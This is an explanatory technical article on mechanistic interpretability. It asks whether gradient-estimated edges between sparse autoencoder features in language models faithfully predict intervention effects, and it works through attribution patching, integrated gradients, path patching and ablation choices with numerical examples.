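# Are Gradient-Based Edges Between Sparse Autoencoder Features Faithful Causal Explanations of a Forward Pass?

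## What a graph over learned features claims about a forward pass

A feature graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a single prediction. Its nodes are patterns in the model's internal activity that a second, much smaller network has learned to detect, and its arrows represent the influence of one pattern on another. These graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Measuring every arrow by experiment takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually estimate the arrows from gradients, the slopes of the model's output with respect to its internal values. Whether the resulting graph is a faithful causal account of the prediction depends on what its arrows mean, and not all researchers define them the same way.

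### The forward pass

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run of that calculation is a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, it begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as a running sum. The vector at each position is the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

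x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies their vectors by a fixed matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

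Much of a forward pass is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. If we freeze the attention weights and the rescaling (layer normalization) that modern transformers apply before each block, the only nonlinear steps left between the input and the logits are the nonlinear functions inside the MLPs. A gradient is a linear approximation, so it can misrepresent the computation only where the computation is nonlinear.

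### Features and the SAE error

The individual values inside an MLP, its neurons, would be the obvious nodes for a graph, but most of them respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

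x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each "feature" is a direction v of length one. Its coefficient f is zero or positive, and at any one position it is zero for nearly all features. The vector b is a constant offset. The last term, ε(x), is the SAE error, whatever the weighted sum does not reproduce.

Suppose the activation has three coordinates, x = (2.1, 1.3, 1.5), and the offset is b = (0.1, 0, 0). The SAE has four features, two of which are active, each with coefficient 2. The feature for plural nouns has direction (1, 0, 0), and the feature for professions has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the offset and the two scaled directions gives (2.1, 1.2, 1.6), so the SAE error, x minus this sum, is (0, 0.1, −0.1). Real SAEs are far wider, and those that Marks and colleagues trained have 64 features for every coordinate of the activation.

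The equation holds exactly however poor the SAE is, because the error term contains whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues rely on this when they substitute the right-hand side for x in the middle of the forward pass. Every number the model computes stays the same, but a researcher can now alter the coefficients and the error separately, or differentiate with respect to each. Both become nodes of the graph.

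The size of the error varies, and it can be large. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a research model with about 70 million parameters. These SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position and leave 12.5 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained at layer 3 and 14.8 per cent at layer 4. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported 1 to 15 per cent for their own SAEs. The error can't be labelled the way a feature can, but the model depends on it. Removing the residual-stream error nodes from Marks and colleagues' circuits severely disrupted the model's performance.

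### Why researchers want edges

A list of active features shows what the model represents at some point in the pass, but not why a later feature became active or which active features mattered for the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a graph in which a feature for "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". Judging from the list alone, the Texas feature could be a by-product of the prompt that has no effect on the answer. An arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" adds the prediction that suppressing the Texas feature and substituting one for California will change the answer to "Sacramento", which it does.

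*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, divides the work into finding the features and then describing how they interact to produce an output. David Udell, who tried to explain forward passes of the small model GPT-2 with a gradient-based graph, wrote that he was looking for the "reasons why".

### Interventions and the indirect effect

Two features that are active together may have no influence on each other, since the same word in the prompt can activate both. To find out whether one influences the other, one has to intervene by running the model, overwriting one internal value, and letting everything after it recompute. In causal inference, this is written do(a = a′), a notation Judea Pearl introduced. It means setting a to a′ regardless of the value the earlier steps would have given it.

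Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for "is" and "are". Their output measure m is log P(are) − log P(is), which equals the difference between the two logits. Take any internal value a, for instance the coefficient of a feature for plural nouns, and let a′ be its value when the prompt is "The teachers". The indirect effect of a is then

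IE = m(The teacher | do(a = a′)) − m(The teacher)

Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher", which makes "is" about twenty times as probable as "are", and the plural-noun coefficient a is 0 on that prompt and 2 on "The teachers". If running "The teacher" again with a forced to 2 gives m = −1, the indirect effect is 2, and the odds have moved towards "are" by a factor of about seven. The effect is called "indirect" because it measures only the part of the change in m that passes through a when the noun becomes plural.

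Patching takes the new value from another prompt. When there is only one prompt, researchers ablate instead, setting the value to zero or to its average over a dataset. An edge involves two nodes, so its effect can be defined in more than one way. Li measures how much the later feature changes when the earlier one does, while Marks and colleagues measure how much of the earlier feature's effect on m passes through the later feature.

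### Why the edges come from gradients

Measuring each indirect effect requires a separate forward pass. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built an early feature graph this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They chose a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, then reran the model once for each feature in the previous layer, ablating that feature and recording how much the target's activation fell. Udell's first study of GPT-2, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, also used a separate altered pass for every feature. The number of passes grows quickly. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so a 20-token prompt would have about 2,000, and they note that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

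One backward pass through the model gives the slope of m with respect to every internal value. Multiplying each slope by the intended change in that value estimates every indirect effect at once. For the simplest version of this method, Marks and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features, whereas patching needs a number of forward passes proportional to the number of components. As Li points out, rerunning the model gives the exact effect of one intervention, while a graph gives first-order estimates for all of them. The approximation saves computation when there are many features to score, but there is little reason to accept it for a single feature.

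### Three claims

Someone who presents a feature graph may be claiming any of three things about it. The most modest is edge accuracy, which means that the score on an edge matches the effect one would measure by intervening. A researcher can check this one edge at a time.

Circuit faithfulness concerns the selected subgraph as a whole. Researchers usually apply a threshold that removes most of a graph's nodes before they display it, and they claim that the remaining subgraph accounts for the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) treats a circuit as faithful if ablating everything outside it does not change the model's performance on the task. In practice, researchers report the fraction of the behaviour that survives this ablation. They often also report circuit completeness, which measures whether the behaviour disappears when they ablate the subgraph itself.

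Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim that the steps in the graph are the steps the model takes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, where many procedures produce the same sorted list and the list does not show which one ran. Ameisen and colleagues test for a match by perturbing internal values and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The concern is greatest when the graph comes from a substitute model, in which transcoders (sparse networks that imitate MLP layers) perform part of the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that such a graph explains the substitute first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. This objection applies less to the Sacramento experiment, because the changed answer comes from the original model.

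A small invented model shows how the claims come apart. On the prompt "The teachers" two features are active, each with coefficient 1: A, for plural nouns, and B, for words that end in s. The output measure is

m = 4 × min(1, A + B)

Either feature alone is enough to bring m to its full value of 4, and m falls to 0 only when both are removed. Since A + B is 2, a small change in A or B doesn't affect m, so the gradient gives both features a score of 0. These scores exactly match the effect of zeroing either feature alone, which leaves m at 4. But a graph that keeps only the nodes with non-zero scores omits both features. Ablating everything outside that graph takes m to 0, so the graph has no circuit faithfulness despite its perfect edge accuracy.

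Suppose a circuit keeps A, drops B, and has an arrow of strength 4 from A to the output. Ablating B does not change m, so this circuit retains the whole behaviour. But the arrow is wrong, since it implies that zeroing A in the intact model would lower m by 4, and m does not change. The circuit is also incomplete, because B alone sustains the behaviour once A is gone.

As an example of a failure of mechanism, suppose the model first computes C = min(1, A + B), a feature for plural subjects, and then m = 4C. A substitute model computes m directly from A and B and contains no C. Zeroing A, B or both gives the same m in both models, so the substitute passes any test confined to those two features and the output. But if A and B are zeroed in the original while C is held at 1, m stays at 4, whereas the graph drawn from the substitute, where A and B act on the output directly, predicts 0.

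Measurements have shown splits of this kind. Li found that a modified estimate predicted the effect of an ablation on next-layer features much better than the usual estimate did, but predicted the resulting change in the model's output worse. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the two-step failure in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoders represented deep chains of steps as sums of shallow ones and still matched the model's behaviour.

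A graph could pass all three tests and still be too complex to follow. A diagram of every active node, with every edge measured exactly, would be nearly as hard to understand as the model. Olah treats simplicity as separate from mechanistic faithfulness, because a lack of simplicity makes understanding more laborious but not false. Ameisen and colleagues write that even their pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Harder pruning gives smaller graphs but lowers circuit faithfulness. Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause that was small enough to annotate by hand, so they tuned their threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Each circuit then accounted for 21 per cent of its model's behaviour.

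## Computing the edges from gradients

Marks and colleagues described their method for building a feature graph in a 2024 preprint and revised parts of it for the 2025 version at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method grew out of work on parts of the model larger than SAE features. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effect of patching an activation from one prompt into another. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same linear approximation to every edge between a model's components and pruned the edges that mattered least. Marks and colleagues instead use SAE features and errors as the nodes. They score every node and discard those with small scores, then do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes.

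### Inserting the SAEs

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues place an SAE at the output of every attention block and every MLP, on the residual stream after every layer, and on the token embeddings. They then replace the activation at each of these points with its SAE decomposition. A feature at one token position becomes a node whose value is a single number, while the value of an error node is a vector with 512 coordinates.

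The SAE computes each coefficient from the activation:

f = ReLU(w · (x − b) + c)

Here w is that feature's weight vector, b is the offset, c is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The SAE uses w to detect the feature in the activation and the direction v to write the feature back.

The next step is to run the model on a pair of prompts and store the value of every node. Marks and colleagues call the prompt they want to explain "clean" and the prompt that supplies the replacement values "patch". In the earlier example, these are "The teacher" and "The teachers". A backward pass from the output measure m on the clean prompt then gives the slope of m with respect to every node's value.

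### Scoring the nodes

Let a be the value of a node on the clean prompt and a′ its value on the patch prompt. Attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as

IE ≈ ∂m/∂a × (a′ − a)

where ∂m/∂a is the slope at the clean value. If there is only one prompt, a′ is 0 and the formula estimates the effect of a zero ablation. In the teacher example, the plural-noun coefficient went from 0 to 2 and the measured effect was 2. If the slope of m at 0 were 0.8, attribution patching would give 1.6.

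Raising a feature's coefficient by one adds its direction v to the activation x, so the slope of m with respect to the coefficient is the dot product of v and the gradient of m with respect to x. In the earlier example, the plural-noun feature (1, 0, 0) and the profession feature (0, 0.6, 0.8) each had coefficient 2. If the slopes of m with respect to the three coordinates of x are 1, 2 and 0.5, the slope is 1 for the plural-noun feature and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 for the profession feature. Zeroing each feature lowers its coefficient by 2, so the estimated effects are −2 and −3.2.

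Zeroing the error has an estimated effect of −0.2 through the second coordinate and +0.05 through the third, for a total of −0.15. An error node has only one score, so influences in opposite directions can cancel.

Marks and colleagues keep a node if the absolute value of its score exceeds a node threshold, T_N. A threshold of 0.2 would keep both features here and drop the error.

### Integrated gradients

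Attribution patching uses the slope at one point, which can be a poor guide to what happens further away. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss components that matter. For example, suppose m = 4 × min(1, a) and a is 3. Zeroing a lowers m from 4 to 0, but m is flat around a = 3, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

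Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with the average of several slopes, measured at points between the old value and the new one:

IE ≈ (1/N) × Σ ∂m/∂a at [αa + (1 − α)a′] × (a′ − a)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example, this means measuring the slope at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 4 at the first four points and 0 at the other six, so it averages 1.6. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −4.8, while the true effect is −4. Using 100 points would give −4.08.

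The 2024 preprint gives this formula as a sum, without the 1/N, while the ICLR version gives the average. Only the average estimates the indirect effect, since the sum would be −48 in the example. Omitting the factor wouldn't change the ranking of the nodes, but it would change which of them pass a fixed threshold.

Integrated gradients takes more computation. Moving one node partway towards its new value changes the nodes after it, so two nodes need separate passes if one feeds into the other. Nodes that don't depend on each other can share a pass. Each of Pythia-70M's six layers has two successive stages, because the attention block and the MLP work in parallel from the same input and the residual stream comes after both. Counting the embeddings, that makes 13 stages, or about 130 forward and backward passes at ten points each. This number still doesn't depend on how many features there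 are. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients despite the extra computation because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

Scoring features together in one pass can change what the score means. In the earlier model with m = 4 × min(1, A + B) and both features at 1, zeroing either feature alone has no effect. If one pass moves A and B towards zero together, their sum falls below 1, where m has a slope. Each feature then gets a score of about −2, which is half of the −4 change in m from removing both.

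### Scoring the edges

For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, the estimate is a product of three numbers:

IE(u → d) ≈ ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u′ − u)

From right to left, the factors are the change in u, the change in d per unit of u, and the change in m per unit of d. Their product estimates how much m would change under an intervention that sets d to the value it would have if u took its new value and every node between them kept its clean value, then runs the rest of the model from d. This is a case of path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as constraining an intervention to one path while leaving the rest of the network untouched.

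Suppose u and d are both features on the residual stream, one layer apart. Raising u by one adds its direction v to the stream. If the attention block and the MLP between them keep their clean outputs, the same v reaches the next SAE. The derivative ∂d/∂u is then w · v if d is active, where w is the vector of d's weights. If d is inactive, the ReLU is flat and the derivative is zero. A feature that is inactive on the clean prompt can therefore have a high node score but no incoming edges, because the node score depends on how m responds to that feature's direction, and m can respond to it even when the feature's coefficient is zero.

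Both derivatives in the edge formula come from the clean prompt, with no averaging along the way. So even when Marks and colleagues score the nodes with integrated gradients, their edge formula is a first-order estimate like attribution patching. (In transcoder graphs, the edges are linear by construction, so the problem does not arise in the same form.)

One backward pass from d gives its derivative with respect to every earlier node, so the number of passes grows with the number of later nodes. Filtering the nodes first keeps the number of passes manageable. But if filtering by node score wrongly removes a feature, the graph also loses every edge to and from it, and the edge step cannot recover them.

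### Subtracting the indirect paths

When there are other nodes between u and d, the ordinary derivative ∂d/∂u includes the influence that passes through them. For example, a residual-stream feature can influence a feature in the next layer directly, because the stream carries it forward, and also by changing what the attention block or the MLP adds to the stream. The graph has separate edges for the routes through the attention block and the MLP, so using the ordinary derivative for the direct edge would count the influence along those routes twice.

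A model with three nodes shows the problem. Let u = 2, let the intermediate node be i = 0.5u, and let d = u + 2i and m = 3d. Then i is 1, d is 4 and m is 12. Setting u to zero makes i, d and m zero too, so m changes by −12.

A unit of u adds 1 to d directly and 2 × 0.5 = 1 through i, so the ordinary derivative of d with respect to u is 2. The edge formula gives 3 × 2 × (−2) = −12 for the direct edge. That is already the whole effect, but the graph also contains the path from u through i to d, which accounts for −6, so the two together would total −18.

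The 2024 preprint of Marks and colleagues corrects this by subtracting, for every intermediate node i, the product of the two derivatives along the path through it:

IE(u → d) ≈ ∂m/∂d × (∂d/∂u − Σ ∂d/∂i × ∂i/∂u) × (u′ − u)

In the example, the product is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The corrected derivative is 2 − 1 = 1, and the direct edge has a score of −6.

| Edge | Slope of m at the later node | Slope of the later node in the earlier one | Change in the earlier node | Score |
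|---|---|---|---|---|
| u → i | 6 | 0.5 | −2 | −6 |
| i → d | 3 | 2 | −1 | −6 |
| u → d, uncorrected | 3 | 2 | −2 | −12 |
| u → d, corrected | 3 | 1 | −2 | −6 |

We can check the corrected score by intervening. Holding i at 1 and setting u to 0 makes d equal to 2 and changes m by −6, to 6. The scores of the two edges leaving u now add up to −12, the full effect of u on m, and so do the scores of the two edges entering d. The scores for u → i and i → d measure the same influence at successive points on one path, so they should not be added together.

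The preprint's formula works when the intermediate nodes don't influence one another. That holds within a layer of Pythia-70M, where the MLP doesn't receive the attention block's output, but not in GPT-2, where the MLP does receive it. For GPT-2, Udell considers four nodes: A on the residual stream, B in the attention block, C in the MLP, and D on the residual stream afterwards. Besides the direct edge from A to D, he lists three indirect paths: A→B→D, A→C→D and A→B→C→D.

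Suppose every direct link has a slope of 1. The ordinary derivative of D with respect to A is then 4, one for each route. The derivative of B with respect to A is 1, and that of D with respect to B is 2 because B also acts through C, so the product for B is 2. The product for C is also 2, because A also acts on C through B. Subtracting both products from 4 leaves 0 instead of the direct link's slope of 1, because both products include the path A→B→C→D. Subtracting each of the three indirect paths once gives the correct slope.

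In the ICLR version, which adds results for Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues treat every intermediate node as a constant when they differentiate d with respect to u, instead of subtracting. With B and C constant, only the direct link remains and the derivative is 1. Both methods must cover all the intermediate nodes, including the SAE errors. If they covered only the nodes above the threshold, any influence that passed through a discarded node would remain in the direct edge.

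### Three adjustments to the backward pass

Marks and colleagues use PyTorch, a software library that computes derivatives automatically by retracing the steps of a calculation. Inserting an SAE leaves every value in the forward pass the same but changes those steps, so the derivatives are wrong without two adjustments. A third adjustment is needed for speed.

The first concerns the SAE error, which is computed by subtracting the SAE's weighted sum from the activation. When the two are added back together, raising the profession coefficient by one adds (0, 0.6, 0.8) to the weighted sum and subtracts the same vector from the error. The total doesn't change, so PyTorch computes a slope of zero for this feature and for every other. Marks and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which makes PyTorch treat the error as a constant during the backward pass. Changing a coefficient then changes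 the activation, as it would in an actual intervention.

The stop-gradient creates a new problem for earlier nodes, whose influence has to pass through the SAE to reach m. An earlier node can change the activation in ways that the SAE's features don't capture. Those changes become part of the error, and the backward pass omits them because the stop-gradient treats the error as a constant. Suppose an earlier node adds (0, 0.8, −0.6) to the activation in the example. This vector is at right angles to both active features, so neither coefficient changes if each feature's detecting weights point in the same direction as the feature. With the slopes of m at 1, 2 and 0.5, the true effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, but the backward pass gives 0. This omission could recur at every SAE between the earlier node and the output, so it would tend to distort the scores of early layers most.

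Marks and colleagues fix this with a pass-through gradient. When the backward pass reaches an SAE, they use the slope of m with respect to the activation after the SAE as the slope for the activation before it. This is correct because the two activations are equal. Earlier nodes then get the slopes they would have had in the original model, while the features keep their own slopes.

They also describe, but don't use, a way to score nodes that avoids both problems. This method runs the original model without inserting anything, finds the slope of m with respect to each activation x, and multiplies that slope by each feature's direction, as in the example with slopes 1 and 1.6.

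The third adjustment, the vector-product trick, matters when the later node d is an SAE error. The derivative of d with respect to u has a row for each coordinate of d, and a backward pass can start from only one number at a time, so computing the rows separately would take 512 passes in Pythia-70M. The edge formula uses only the sum of the rows weighted by ∂m/∂d, so Marks and colleagues compute ∂m/∂d first, take its dot product with d, and run a second backward pass from the resulting number.

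For instance, let d = (2u, −u), and let m have slopes 3 and 1. Going row by row gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Combining the coordinates first gives 3 × 2u + 1 × (−u) = 5u, which also has slope 5.

Computing without the trick would give the same answer, but much more slowly. The trick can introduce an error if the slopes from the first pass are not held constant during the second. For example, if a single coordinate has d = u and m = d², then at u = 2 the slope of m with respect to d is 2d = 4. Multiplying d by a fixed 4 gives 4u, whose slope with respect to u is 4, which is correct. If PyTorch also differentiates the multiplier, the product is 2u × u = 2u², whose slope at u = 2 is 8.

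### Thresholds, positions and examples

Marks and colleagues drop edges whose absolute score is below an edge threshold, T_E. They set the node and edge thresholds by hand, using 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges in the case of agreement across a relative clause. Since m is a difference of log-probabilities, an effect of 0.1 changes the odds between the two verbs by about 10 per cent, and 0.01 changes them by about 1 per cent.

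The preprint uses different cut-offs for other circuits. The node and edge cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.02 for simple agreement, 0.4 and 0.04 for number sequences, and 0.25 and 0.001 for predicting "to" before a verb. One diagram may therefore have more edges than another because the researchers chose a lower cut-off, not because the model's computation is more complex.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a chosen level on the output measure. This avoids a hand-picked threshold, though someone must still choose the level.

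Marks and colleagues usually work with many prompts, so they also have to combine the scores, and their method depends on whether the prompts follow a template. In the agreement prompts, the subject and the end of the relative clause are always in the same positions, so they treat a feature at two positions as two nodes and average each score over the prompts. The graph can then show information moving from the subject to the end of the clause.

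Ordinary text has no such alignment. For the biographies in one of their experiments, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's scores over all positions in a text, then average over texts. Each feature then appears only once in the graph, and the edges no longer show which positions they connect. Summing also favours features that are active often. A feature with a score of 0.02 at each of ten positions totals 0.2 and passes a threshold of 0.1, although its score at any single position would not.

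Both the sums and the averages keep the signs of the scores, so opposite effects cancel. A feature that raises m by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half has an average of zero, and the threshold removes it. An averaged graph can leave out a feature that matters in every forward pass it summarizes. It can also include an edge that is absent from a given pass if the edge is strong enough in the others. To explain one prediction, a researcher has to compute the graph from that prompt alone, or from one pair.

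### A version based on the loss

Udell did this for individual GPT-2-small prompts, with a few changes. He took the largest nodes by absolute score in every sublayer, where Marks and colleagues apply one threshold to the whole graph. His output measure was the cross-entropy loss, L = −log P(correct token), which falls as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. For a feature with coefficient f, Udell defines the node score as

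f × ∂L/∂f

and describes it as the feature's contribution to the loss. For a zero ablation, however, the change in the coefficient is 0 − f, so attribution patching gives −f × ∂L/∂f. The two have the same size and opposite signs.

Suppose f is 2 and the slope of the loss is −0.3, so the feature helps the model predict the correct token. Udell's score is −0.6, because the presence of the feature lowers the loss. The estimated effect of zeroing it is +0.6, because its removal raises the loss. Marks and colleagues also use −log P as the measure when they have single prompts, but they score the ablation, so the same feature would come out positive in their graph. The edges differ in the same way. Udell describes an edge as the earlier feature's contribution to the loss by way of the later one, or

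fᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ × ∂L/∂fⱼ

in the notation used above, and zeroing the earlier feature reverses the sign. Selecting nodes by absolute score gives the same result under either convention. But anyone who checks such an edge by ablation should expect a change in the opposite direction.

The choice of measure also affects how well a gradient predicts the effect of an ablation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is P − 1, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. For "Make America Great", one of Udell's prompts, GPT-2-small gives "Again" a probability of 95 per cent, so the gradient is only −0.05. If removing a feature lowered that logit by 5 and left the others alone, the gradient would predict a rise in the loss of 0.25, but the actual rise would be about 2.1. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities avoids this problem because it equals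 the difference between their logits, so its gradient with respect to each logit is constant.

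## Choosing the intervention an edge should predict

An edge score predicts the result of an experiment. If the edge from feature u to feature d has a score of −3, something should fall by 3 when a researcher changes u. But the score has no true value to match until someone specifies the new value of u, which other parts of the model may change in response, and where to measure the fall.

Suppose d = ReLU(u − 1) and u is 3 on the prompt, so d is 2 and its slope with respect to u is 1.

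| New value of u | Actual change in d | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

The gradient gives an exact estimate as long as u stays at 1 or above. Below 1, d stays at zero, but the linear estimate keeps falling. The same edge therefore predicts the effect of one intervention exactly and overestimates the effect of another by 50 per cent.

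### The value to set

For a single prompt, researchers usually set the feature to zero. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, chose ablation because it has no strength to tune. Scaling a feature down instead requires picking a fraction, and that choice can determine whether the edge looks accurate.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing a value with its dataset mean is slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. This argument is weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. Their means also tend to be close to zero. A feature with a coefficient of 3 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.03, so the two ablations are nearly the same.

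On templated prompts, a feature's mean can differ a lot from both its patch value and zero. If a plural-noun feature is 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean at that position is 1, a value it never takes. Marks and colleagues replace features with position-specific means when they test whole circuits, but they use patch values or zeros when they score nodes and edges. A circuit could therefore do badly on their test even if every score correctly predicted the effect of patching or zeroing.

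Heimersheim and Nanda usually recommend taking the new value from a contrasting prompt, because this isolates one difference, while ablation damages anything the activation contributes to. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation shows where it processes the prompt's language. But a feature with the same value on both prompts has no measured effect, however much the model depends on it. For example, patching between "The teacher" and "The teachers" will not reveal a feature that makes a verb likely after either noun.

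The result also depends on which prompt the researcher runs and which one supplies the values. Inserting values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the earlier model with m = 4 × min(1, A + B), setting A or B alone to 0 when both are 1 (noising) does not change m, but setting either to 1 when both are 0 (denoising) raises m from 0 to 4. If the formula were m = 4 × A × B, noising would identify both features and denoising would identify neither.

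A partial change, such as reducing u by a tenth, is the easiest for a gradient to predict. Syed and colleagues gradually moved one edge's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value and found that the output measure followed a curve. A small step mainly tests whether the researcher computed the slope correctly and provides much less evidence about what would happen without the feature.

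### What to do with the SAE error

There are two ways to remove a feature from an activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) defines zero ablation as subtracting the feature's coefficient times its direction at every position after the first, which leaves the SAE error in place. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) instead replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and zeros the feature inside it. Its baseline run uses the full reconstruction, so the error is missing from both the baseline and the ablated run.

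Two interventions can have different effects even when they set the same feature to the same value. Suppose the SAE error also contributes to d, so that d = ReLU(u + e − 1) with u = 3 and e = 1. With the error included, zeroing u lowers d from 3 to 0. Without it, zeroing u lowers d from 2 to 0. The gradient predicts a change of −3 in both cases, which is correct only when the error is included.

Part of u's influence on d may pass through the error of an SAE between them. Holding that error at its clean value blocks this part, which is right for a direct edge. Measuring the full effect of changing u requires letting the errors of later SAEs change in response.

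### Direct and total effects

Changing a feature and letting the rest of the model run measures its total effect, which includes every route to the output. The direct effect includes only the connection between two nodes. In the three-node example of the previous section, zeroing u changed m by −12, while the direct edge from u to d had a score of −6. Someone who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the edge's score was half as large as it should be.

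Path patching, the intervention behind Marks and colleagues' edge formula, measures the direct effect in three runs. The first run stores the clean values. The second changes u, keeps the nodes between u and d at their clean values, and records the resulting value of d. The third uses the clean prompt again, sets d to that recorded value, and measures m.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A changes C in both, but only the second has a direct connection from A to C, which path patching can detect. They suggest starting with large pieces of the model and using path patching later to test which components interact.

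Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which nodes the graph contains. If there is no SAE on the attention output, influence through attention belongs to the edge between the residual-stream features on either side. Adding that SAE would move the influence to other edges without changing the model. Transcoder graphs freeze the attention weights, so a test that lets those weights change includes effects that the graph's edges exclude.

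### Where to read the effect

A researcher can measure the effect of an intervention at the next feature or at the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an SAE feature's activation a legitimate measure, and it is useful for finding out what controls that feature. But a large change in a feature may have little effect on the model's prediction.

Let d = ReLU(u − 1) again, with u = 3, and let m = 3 × min(1, d). Lowering u to 2 lowers d from 2 to 1 but leaves m at 3. Lowering u to 0 brings both d and m to 0. Since m is flat around d = 2, an edge score that includes the slope of m is 0. This is correct for the smaller change but misses the fall of 3 in m for the larger one. A score for the effect of u on d alone would be exact for the smaller change but would overestimate the effect of the larger one.

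Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers most for measuring effects on the output, but it can mislead in denoising experiments, where the corrupted prompt usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately makes the wrong answer less likely, which improves the difference even though the patch has restored nothing. They recommend checking the two answers separately.

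### Interventions that mislead

Some interventions put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by comparing two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds large random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the original answer returned. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLPs around layer 16 gave a peak two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak, so no fixed correction would reconcile the two methods.

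Zhang and Nanda also examined how GPT-2-small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. When they added noise to the token embeddings, this head appeared harmful on two of their three measures. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the head reads the embeddings directly. They call their evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing tokens instead, so that the corrupted prompt resembles ordinary input.

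Zeroing a single SAE feature can also create an unusual state. In many models, a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often build this direction from several features that are only partly aligned with it. For example, suppose the activation is (14, 0) and the first coordinate is the dominant direction. An SAE can reproduce it with two features, (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with coefficient 25. The second coordinates, 24 and −24, cancel. Zeroing the first feature leaves (7, −24), so the second coordinate is now large when it was originally zero.

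Delisle and Tan took the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage in each of four models and removed only the part of each feature perpendicular to the dominant direction. This alone caused 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage from full ablation. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. An accurate measurement of an edge involving one of these features would mostly reflect how one SAE happened to divide the activation. They did not find this pattern among the top features of the Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. Patching from a similar prompt should reduce the problem, since massive activations depend little on the input and the cancelling coefficients would barely change.

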